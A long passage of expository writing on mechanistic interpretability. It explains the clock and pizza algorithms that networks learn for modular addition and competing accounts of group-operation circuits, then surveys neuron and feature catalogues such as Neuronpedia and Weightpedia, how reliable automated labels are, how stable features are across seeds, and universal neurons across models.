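### Addition as rotation

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues read from the weights places the numbers around a circle, much like the helix that other researchers found in language models. It adds two numbers by adding their angles. With a modulus of 7, each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. To add 5 and 4, it adds 257.1 degrees and 205.7 degrees. The sum is 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2.

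The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the angles. For a number *a* and a frequency *k*, the angle is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*P* and *P* is the modulus. The network combines two angles using the identities

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 5 + 4, the first line gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees. The last step scores every possible answer *c*:

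score of *c* = sum, over frequencies, of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The cosine is at its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. Neighbouring answers also score well at any one frequency, so the network uses several:

| Possible answer to 5 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
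| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second frequency widens the lead of the right answer from 0.38 to 1.60.

The trained network used five of 56 possible frequencies. A sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variation in its logits, and 433 of the 512 neurons mostly followed a single frequency. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%, so everything else was apparently noise.

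The team then measured the circuit at earlier points in training. It had formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400. Performance on new sums improved suddenly afterwards, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of this way of tracking a mechanism through training.

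### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the clock and found that a small change to the network produced a different algorithm. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention can only add the two numbers' vectors together, whereas ordinary attention provides a way to multiply them, as the clock's identities require.

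The constant-attention network uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 5 and 4 in the example above, the midpoint is at 231.4 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, the same total as before. Neurons can do the doubling without multiplication because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value. Midpoints with the same answer fall along one line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc into slices, which explains the name "pizza".

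The two algorithms give slightly different scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. It is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 5 + 2, because 5 and 2 are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. A pizza network's output should therefore be less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle.

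The constant-attention network showed this pattern. When Zhong and colleagues cut its input down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero at particular differences between the two numbers. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%, because each circle works at differences where the others fail. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's logits. The clock formula explained 75%, which might have seemed a good fit without the pizza formula for comparison.

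They then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. As attention got stronger, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching at higher attention strengths. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in clean circles, and no more than 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others used lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which the team left for later study.

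These results did not contradict the tests on the original network, whose design was close to that of the ordinary-attention model. But they showed that those tests could not distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. Both depend on a few frequencies, so removing a frequency would damage either algorithm.

### Two accounts of the same permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of actions in which any two combine into a third and each can be undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where the result of combining two reorderings can depend on which comes first. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine such reorderings and proposed a general version of the clock in *A Toy Model of Universality*.

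In their account, the network looks up a matrix for each action and multiplies the two matrices. It then scores each candidate *c* by

trace of (matrix of *a*) × (matrix of *b*) × (inverse matrix of *c*)

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when *c* is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), the clock's score.

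A set of matrices that can stand in for a group this way is called a representation. The main network used two representations. One records only whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the other, called the "standard" representation, consists of 4 × 4 matrices. The traces from these two explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the product matrices from the neurons' activations, and removing the one for the standard representation raised the loss from nearly zero to above that of random guessing.

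*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up and concluded that the networks use a different method. In its simplest example, a neuron detects whether the combined reordering moves object 1 to place 5. The first reordering moves object 1 to some intermediate place, and the neuron receives an input of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on that place. The second reordering moves whatever is in one of the places to place 5, and the neuron receives the number for that place with its sign reversed. The two inputs cancel only if the places match. There are 25 possible pairings of object and place, and knowing which of them hold identifies the reordering.

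The reorderings that share such a fact form a coset, a block of the group defined by one of its subgroups. Across 228 networks trained on five or six objects, more than 99% of neurons had values that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. The account also implies that replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, because a ReLU discards negative mismatches. This change cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

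The same weights can support both accounts because the two calculations produce related scores. For the standard representation, the trace equals the number of objects that the combined reordering and the candidate *c* send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts matching places will therefore produce logits that look like traces, even if it never multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this result and reported that they could not find the matrix multiplication, except in the odd-or-even case, where each matrix is a single number.

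### An explanation tested by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024) argued that both teams had correctly described individual neurons without explaining how the neurons work together. In their account, the standard representation has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each reordering of the five objects shuffles them. A complete circuit has 25 neurons, one for every pair of vectors. The circuit's output for a candidate answer depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, and is highest when they are the same.

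Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input has this form exactly when it has both properties the earlier teams had reported. Their account also explained why networks in the first study learned the standard representation more often than another with matrices of the same size. The other representation needs at least ten vectors, and so 100 neurons.

They tested each explanation unusually strictly, by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network, ideally faster than trying every input. The guarantee has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. On 100 networks trained on five objects, the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and took about a third as long as trying every input.

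For roughly half the networks, though, the new explanation gave no guarantee, and Wu and colleagues claimed to understand only the other half. The zero for cosets is also weak evidence, since they acknowledged that their translation into a program may have been needlessly pessimistic. More worryingly, when they repeated the earlier interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, the results pointed the same way as before. Interventions that come out as predicted are evidence for an explanation, but these would also have supported a wrong one.

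### Attempts at a single account

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime modulus has no factors to divide by, so in this account each frequency instead narrows the answer to a rough group of numbers close together on its circle, and a handful of frequencies together leave only one candidate.

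The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks matched this prediction. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, they tended to use frequencies that produce exact remainder groups. The team could not explain why the number of frequencies is about half the modulus in networks without trainable embeddings or extra layers, or how many neurons each frequency needs.

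This account covers both the clock and the pizza by describing them less precisely, so the two can still differ in detail. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers soon made the stronger claim that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had published, and examined the pre-ReLU activations of all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks the inputs formed a filled disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm, whereas a pure clock would give a ring. They found the same pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks.

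That is good evidence that the two networks are alike at the stage where they were supposed to differ most, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured at later stages remain. They scored each network from 0 to 1, with a low score meaning that its confidence depends heavily on the distance between the two numbers being added. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some dependence on distance in both kinds of network, so the remaining difference may be one of degree. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail an "algorithm" should include.

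Papers from June 2026 still disagree on whether the clock and the pizza are distinct algorithms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the clock to modular multiplication, credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying all the known addition algorithms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites the clock and the pizza as qualitatively different.

The dispute over groups is closer to agreement. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats Wu and colleagues as having united the matrix and coset accounts, although Wu and colleagues' explanation fitted only about half of their own networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, under an idealised form of training, each neuron converges to a single representation for any finite group. For modular addition, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces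 the frequency each neuron learns to its random starting weights. Both results explain where the parts come from, but the rival accounts already mostly agreed on what those parts are.

Much of the 2023 explanation has survived, including the circles, the few frequencies and the peak at the right answer. *Assign and Add* (2026) starts from these features to study a harder task, in which a network must first look up the values of variables and then add them. Researchers still dispute the middle step, where the network combines the two angles. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) returns to the original network and measures how its MLP block responds to small, continuous changes in its inputs, which the 12,769 whole-number sums do not test.

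Researchers could find these disagreements because the modular addition network is so simple. They could retrain it at will, check every input and compare its weights with well-understood mathematics. A second explanation of a circuit in a large language model would be much easier to miss. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites a study in which researchers listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. They found that a single network could have several circuits that made no errors, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

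## Public catalogues of neurons and features

Researchers studying networks larger than the one for modular addition often have to start from someone else's record of what a unit does, and several public catalogues now collect these records. An entry usually gives the unit's location in the network, the inputs that activate it most, a picture or short label for what it seems to respond to, and its strongest connections to other units or to the model's output.

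One entry on the website Neuronpedia describes feature 26399 of a sparse autoencoder for the first MLP block of Pythia-70M, a small language model. GPT-4o mini wrote its label, "descriptors related to visual representations, particularly in scientific or analytical contexts". The entry also lists the neurons most aligned with the feature, how often it is active (about 0.18% of the time), and the tokens it makes more or less likely. The tokens it promotes most include "creen", "mith", "ystem" and "ensor", which look like the ends of words beginning with "s". The label doesn't cover this pattern and has no accuracy score, so a careful reader would treat it as a guess.

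Each Neuronpedia entry has a fixed link that specifies the model, the autoencoder and the feature number. Without it, two groups discussing "the Texas feature in Gemma" could easily mean different features, since several respond to Texas. The feature number alone isn't enough, because another autoencoder for the same layer would number its features differently.

### Hand-made families and Microscope

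In 2020, the OpenAI team that studied curve detectors published a catalogue of the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1. The team sorted them into families, such as line detectors, fur detectors and high-low frequency detectors. The catalogue grew out of Chris Olah's attempt to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network.

The team compared the exercise to Mendeleev arranging the chemical elements on cards before anyone had a theory that explained the pattern. They suspected that some families were real, but called many others categories of convenience or had little confidence in them. They wrote whole articles about some neurons and spent only a few minutes on many others, so a neuron's place in the catalogue doesn't indicate how well anyone has tested it.

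Readers could at least check the team's choices. Clicking on a neuron showed its weights to the 50 neurons it was most strongly connected to in the previous layer and the 50 in the next. The team also compared its families with the output of Network Dissection, an earlier method that automatically matches neurons to labelled visual concepts. Network Dissection had matched neuron 372 most closely to cats, but the team thought the neuron detected whiskers pointing left.

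OpenAI's *Microscope*, also from 2020, covered more networks in less depth. It offered feature visualisations for every neuron in the main layers of eight or nine vision models (the announcement gives both numbers). Producing these images for a whole network can take hundreds of GPU hours. Because OpenAI had generated them in advance, looking up a neuron took seconds instead of minutes. OpenAI said this speed had been essential for discovering unexpected features such as the high-low frequency detectors. But the entries were mostly images, so visitors still had to work out what each neuron did.

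A link also works only while its host keeps the site running. The InceptionV1 families were published as downloadable files, and Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, in March 2025 that its code was open source and four terabytes of its data were available.

### Automatic labels and Neuronpedia

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, too many to sort by hand. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 label them. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), OpenAI's researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL, picked the five excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron, and asked GPT-4 to summarise what activated the neuron.

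To score a label, a language model read it and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of sample text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Most labels scored low. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that about 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, while another team counted about 1,700, both less than 1% of the neurons.

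Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 small's neurons, using OpenAI's data and code. At first it was partly a game, whose players wrote more than 3,000 labels. Over half of these scored higher than GPT-4's labels on OpenAI's scoring method. The site later added features from sparse autoencoders, and by late November 2026 visitors could search 50 million features and other directions. It held more than five terabytes of data on models that included Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small, Gemma 4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. That month, Neuronpedia also returned to neurons, announcing 8.6 million from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

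Two of Neuronpedia's featured collections come from Google DeepMind. Gemma Scope (2024) provides autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, often in several sizes. Layer 20 of the smallest model, for example, has autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Gemma Scope 2, which Neuronpedia featured in its January 2026 update, provides autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

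*Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* acknowledged that a feature's top-activating examples can mislead, and described servers that let users type in new text and see whether the feature responds. This test can quickly show that a label is too broad, but it can't show whether the model uses the feature.

### Weightpedia and CSP-Atlas

The newest catalogues cover a model that OpenAI trained to be easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) introduced small transformers trained with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron has few connections. In the catalogued model, which was trained on Python code, about 99% of the weights are zero.

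Lin and colleagues added this model to Neuronpedia in April 2026, with a warning that the work had "not yet been fully validated". The usual labelling software had produced useless labels like "snippets of code", so they wrote a new version for Python. They had to label each neuron twice, because strongly negative activations also carry meaning in this model. For example, one neuron is strongly positive on the keyword "for" and strongly negative on the function name "sorted".

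Weightpedia, created by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), catalogues individual weights instead of neurons. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they set a weight to zero, found the tokens where this changed the model's predictions most, and asked a language model to write a short Python function that picks out such tokens. For one weight in block 6, the function checks whether the token is "import" or "from".

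A function can be tested in a way that an English label can't. Removing a weight everywhere raises the model's loss by some amount. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim restored the weight only where the function said it mattered and measured the share of the damage this repaired. They then restored it only in the other places, which should repair very little:

score = the smaller of (share repaired where the function applies) and (1 − share repaired everywhere else)

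For a weight in Pythia-70M that seemed to matter at punctuation marks, the two shares were 79% and 19%, which gives a score of 0.79. A weight counted as interpretable if it scored at least 0.75 with a function that applied to no more than half of all tokens. The strictest test required a good average over ten samples of text that the language model had not seen:

| Share of sampled nonzero weights that passed | Text used to write the function | Ten new samples |
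|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| A second sparse model, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| An ordinary model with the same design as the second | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The drop for the two ordinary models shows how easily a label can fit the text it came from but no other text. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse transformers, which matches neither column.) Using a different language model as the labeller changed the percentages by up to 30 points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

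In the sparse model, labels for weights can be more precise than labels for neurons. For example, one neuron fires mostly on numbers and could naturally be labelled "detects digits", while the functions for its nine input weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. However, a function describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, and short tests on nearby tokens can't express an idea like "refers to a person".

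*CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) started from the programming language instead. It covers 106 Python concepts: 43 kinds of syntax, such as loops and imports, and 63 built-in objects, such as "print" and "list". Wilam ran 63,800 short programs through the model and found, for every concept, units that were active regardless of what the concept appeared with. Units that are active for almost any Python code would also qualify, so this is weaker evidence of dedicated circuits than it sounds.

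A better test used programs in which the keyword appears but does not act as code, such as in a comment containing the word "break". For six simple statements, including "break" and "import", only 16 units in layer 5 passed the highest activation threshold, and ten of them (62.5%) responded to the statement and not to the bare word. None of the 36 units for built-in objects did so. Wilam did not switch any units off, so it is unknown whether the model relies on them.

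A neuron's address needs a definition as well as a number, because the three references do not all use "neuron" the same way. In CSP-Atlas, it means one coordinate of an MLP block's output, whereas in Neuronpedia and Weightpedia it means a unit inside the block. Neuron 300 of layer 5 is therefore a different thing in CSP-Atlas than in the other two, although all three describe the same model.

### How accurate the labels are

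Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. The neurons fired 64% of the time when a sentence contained something their label covered, and the label covered the text 50% of the time when a neuron fired. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

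These labels scored high because the scoring used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label says "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%. Among the 300 labels, a higher original score did not predict better results on the new test.

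Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. For example, they gave GPT-2 XL a sentence that converts miles to kilometres, took the neurons with number-related labels, and replaced their activations with those from a sentence with a different distance. If the model uses those neurons to represent the distance, its answer should change to match. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons with number-related labels had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words in the test sentences.

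Replacing whole MLP layers did change the answers, so the layers contained the concepts, but Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. A label may therefore describe a neuron's activity correctly and still be a poor guide to which neuron to edit. Huang and colleagues also objected to writing labels in English. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", which leaves it unclear what the label predicts. They suggested using a formal language such as computer code, much as Weightpedia later did.

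All of this concerned a 2023 method applied to neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, so a single short label was bound to miss some of what they respond to. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a method for finding a neuron's several meanings and reports that its explanations predict activations significantly better than labels written in a single pass.

Labels for groups of transcoder features have also done fairly well in recent tests. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes a system that wrote new labels using five of Neuronpedia's text examples for each feature, then grouped similar features and labelled the groups. A language model that saw a group's label and ten texts could tell which five activated the group about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human-made groups scored about the same. But on arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure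 that earlier researchers had found. This is a good reason for catalogues to keep the underlying examples, so that other people can relabel the features with better methods or for a different purpose.

### Different seeds, different features

Even an accurately labelled feature can depend on chance in the autoencoder's training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random initial weights. They then paired the features of the two autoencoders as closely as possible, once by input weights and once by output weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

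Autoencoders with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while those with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Training more autoencoders slowly reduced the number of features found in only one of them. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest partner in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a full list of what the model "truly" uses. They also learned from DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope had started from the same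 random seed, so features from different layers may match better than they would have with independent seeds.

One reply is that the instability depends on how researchers train the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller autoencoders, longer training and an older design. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features with suitable design choices, and argued that researchers should routinely measure this consistency. This average can't be compared directly with the 30% and 42%, which are the shares of features above a threshold. Researchers also can't rely on good performance instead of measuring consistency, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that similar behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

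Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, replied differently, arguing that the features that fail to reappear matter less. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features, found in at most 5% of runs, were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels mentioned word fragments much more often (38.9% against 11.3%). Removing unstable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features.

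The higher reappearance rate is compatible with the earlier result, because these autoencoders were much smaller than the one for Llama and the matching rule used only output weights. The more useful finding is that unstable features from different runs fill much the same region of the activation space, even though their directions differ. The loop of curve orientations in InceptionV1 is a simple example. An unstable catalogue entry may therefore describe a real part of the model's activity, but with arbitrary boundaries.

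### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also produced features with plausible labels, and that the usual scores did not rate these labels badly. A high score therefore does not by itself show that a label has captured something the model learned.

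This can happen because a transformer with random weights still gives each token its own vector. An autoencoder can therefore find features that respond to particular words, and a language model can label those features correctly. Such labels describe the text going into the network rather than anything the network has learned. A high score alone is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects training, though the result doesn't show that features in trained models are meaningless. Gerasimov and colleagues took the result as a reason to include random networks as a control. Tests like theirs, which remove a feature and measure the effect on a trained model's predictions, address more directly whether the feature reflects training.

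### Carrying labels to another model

Training autoencoders and labelling their features is expensive, and each new model needs its own. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, tried to reuse the labels of one well-documented model. Their "atlas" was a Gemma Scope autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 labelled features. They ran the same 500,000 pieces of text through Gemma and a new model, and recorded the highest activation of every unit on each text. This gave two tables, *C* for the atlas and *A* for the new model. They then looked for a translation *T* between the two:

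minimise ‖*A* − *CT*ᵀ‖², subject to *TT*ᵀ = *I*

The condition limits *T* to rotations and reflections, so *T* can turn or flip the atlas to fit the new model but can't stretch it. Each row of *T* describes one unit of the new model as a mixture of atlas features. To find units related to chess, a researcher selects the atlas feature labelled as chess terminology and looks for the rows that match it best. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the best match was a neuron that responds to chess notation.

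To test the translation, the team used translated features to rank new texts, and checked whether the texts that activated the original feature in Gemma ranked highest. Scores for GPT-2 and several Qwen, Ministral and Llama models ranged from 0.36 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores 0.046. The translation preserves much of the meaning, but many texts are still ranked wrongly.

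A second test used 454 neurons from one Llama layer that already had reliable labels. Sentences generated to match each label were run through Gemma to build a search for the corresponding neuron. The correct neuron nearly always came first, for a score of 0.97 out of 1. However, the search seems to have covered only those 454 neurons, which is much easier than searching all 14,336 in the layer. The paper's score for random ranking is 0.015, as expected with 454 candidates, whereas with the whole layer it would be below 0.001.

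The translated directions can also change what a model writes. When the team added the direction for London to Llama's activations and asked for a joke, Llama told one about a Londoner bringing a ladder to a party. Across ten concepts, adding directions at several layers of Llama at once achieved 85% of the possible increase in on-topic answers, compared with under 2% for random directions. Adding them at a single layer achieved between 27% and 55%.

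These tests measure how well the translation works but don't check whether the atlas labels are right. The labels came from automated methods, and any mistakes in them would carry over to the new model. The atlas also contains only the features that one autoencoder found in Gemma, so a concept missing from it would have no label to transfer.

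## Do the same neurons and circuits appear in other models and tasks?

Translating one model's labels into another's works best if the two models contain similar units. In 2020, the evidence for such similarity was a few resemblances between vision networks. Researchers have since compared thousands of neurons at a time across separately trained models, and tracked circuits through training, across model sizes and across tasks.

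### Matching neurons by their activations

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied five copies of GPT-2 trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Neuron 300 in one copy has no particular relation to neuron 300 in another, so the team ran the same 100 million tokens of text through all five and compared activations. For a neuron *a* in one model and a neuron *b* in another,

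correlation = average over tokens of [(activation of *a* − mean of *a*) ÷ spread of *a*] × [(activation of *b* − mean of *b*) ÷ spread of *b*]

where the spread is the standard deviation. The result is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall exactly together, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the text is the four tokens "Well , I know", and a neuron in the first model has activations of 0, 4, 0 and 0, so it fires only on the comma. One neuron in the second model has activations of 1, 3, 0 and 0, and another has 0, 0, 0 and 4. Their correlations with the first model's neuron are 0.94 and −0.33, so the neuron with activations of 1, 3, 0 and 0 is the better match.

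With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match may look good even if individual neurons have no special status. The team therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing each layer's activations, which keeps most of the layer's information but breaks up its neurons. A neuron's score was

excess correlation = best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture

averaged over the other four models. If the best random mixture in the example reached 0.3, the excess would be 0.64. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they said that no threshold is principled.

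Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) counted as universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A universal neuron usually had a good match in all four other models, and matching neurons tended to be at similar depths.

These shares are low given that the models had the same design and training data, which the team chose as the most favourable conditions for finding matches. The other 95% to 99% of neurons may still represent the same features in each model, because two models can spread a feature over different mixtures of neurons, so that no single pair matches. Sparse autoencoders can find such mixtures, but their features also depend on the random seed.

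### What the universal neurons do

The most common universal neurons respond to one word or part of a word. They are mostly in the first two layers and often have near-duplicates in the same model. For 18 of the 26 letters, Gurnee and colleagues found a universal neuron that fires most strongly on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens beginning with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token (a comma, for example), to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as places in Japan. Universal neurons typically fire rarely but strongly, as one would expect of a neuron with a single meaning.

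The team also calculated from the weights which output tokens' logits each neuron raises or lowers. One neuron raises the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Another lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Neurons that promote a set of tokens become more common after the middle of the network, and neurons that suppress a set outnumber them at the very end. This pattern was nearly identical in all five copies of GPT-2 medium and largely the same in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

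Oddly, neurons that suppress years fire far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that many imperfect neurons, some raising a token's probability and some lowering it, combine into a better-calibrated estimate than any single neuron could give.

Neuron 23.945 in GPT-2 medium (layer 23, neuron 945) has unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on any token's logit. Just before the output, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size, so when this neuron adds a large vector, everything else in the stream shrinks. The logits then move closer together, and the model becomes less confident. Fixing the neuron at high values confirmed this, but raising its activation sometimes made the model more confident, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

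Another neuron, 4.3594, can effectively switch off an attention head. A head's attention always adds up to one, so when many heads have nothing to contribute, they put their attention on the token that marks the beginning of the text, from which they copy very little. When the team removed the neuron's positive activations from the input to head 5.0, the head attended less to that token and produced a larger output.

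### Universal neurons during training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measure to five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training. It compared one copy with each of the others separately, using 5 million tokens. The universal share was 4.74% a quarter of the way through training, 5.56% at the halfway point and 5.71% at three quarters. These figures depend heavily on the threshold. At the three-quarter point, the share was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6.

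More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. The first checkpoint already had most of the final number of universal neurons, so the study doesn't show how early they form.

The team then set the universal neurons' outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions far more than doing the same to non-universal neurons, and the effect was largest in the first layer. That fits the finding that word-specific neurons are concentrated in the early layers, since later layers depend on the model having identified the words.

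It is less clear that these neurons matter because they are universal. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have large weights, so removing them should do more damage anyway. A fairer comparison would use non-universal neurons with weights of similar size. Nandan and colleagues also reported that removing all the non-universal neurons, about 95% of the total, changed the predictions very little. This result is hard to reconcile with the work on indirect objects, in which removing most of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks reversed which of the two names the model rated more likely.

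### Vision models, and what happens as models grow

Vision researchers have searched across models that differ much more from one another. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) compared eight models, including an ordinary image classifier, CLIP and three image generators. A generator starts from random numbers instead of a picture, so the team recorded its activations while it produced 1,600 images, then ran the other models on those images. They resized the activation maps to the same grid and correlated them over all images and positions.

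The researchers kept a pair of units only if each was among the other's five best matches, then used the generator's units to link matches across several models. This typically produced around 50 shared concepts, including parts of objects, such as hands and faces, and simpler properties, such as contours, shading and the colour red. The matches were good enough to edit pictures. When the researchers adjusted a cat generator's input until its units' activations matched those of their partners on a photograph of a dog, the generator produced a cat in the dog's pose.

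A relative rule like this sets no minimum correlation, so the count of 50 can't be compared with the percentages for GPT-2. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, made the rule stricter, requiring each neuron to be the other's single best match. They applied it to language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion, pairing models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia and OPT. The results closely followed

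number of matched neurons = *c* × (total number of neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both kinds of model. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls to 40% of what it was. Gurnee and colleagues had suspected that the universal share falls with size but had too few models to tell. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, so the growth isn't just a result of having more neurons to choose from.

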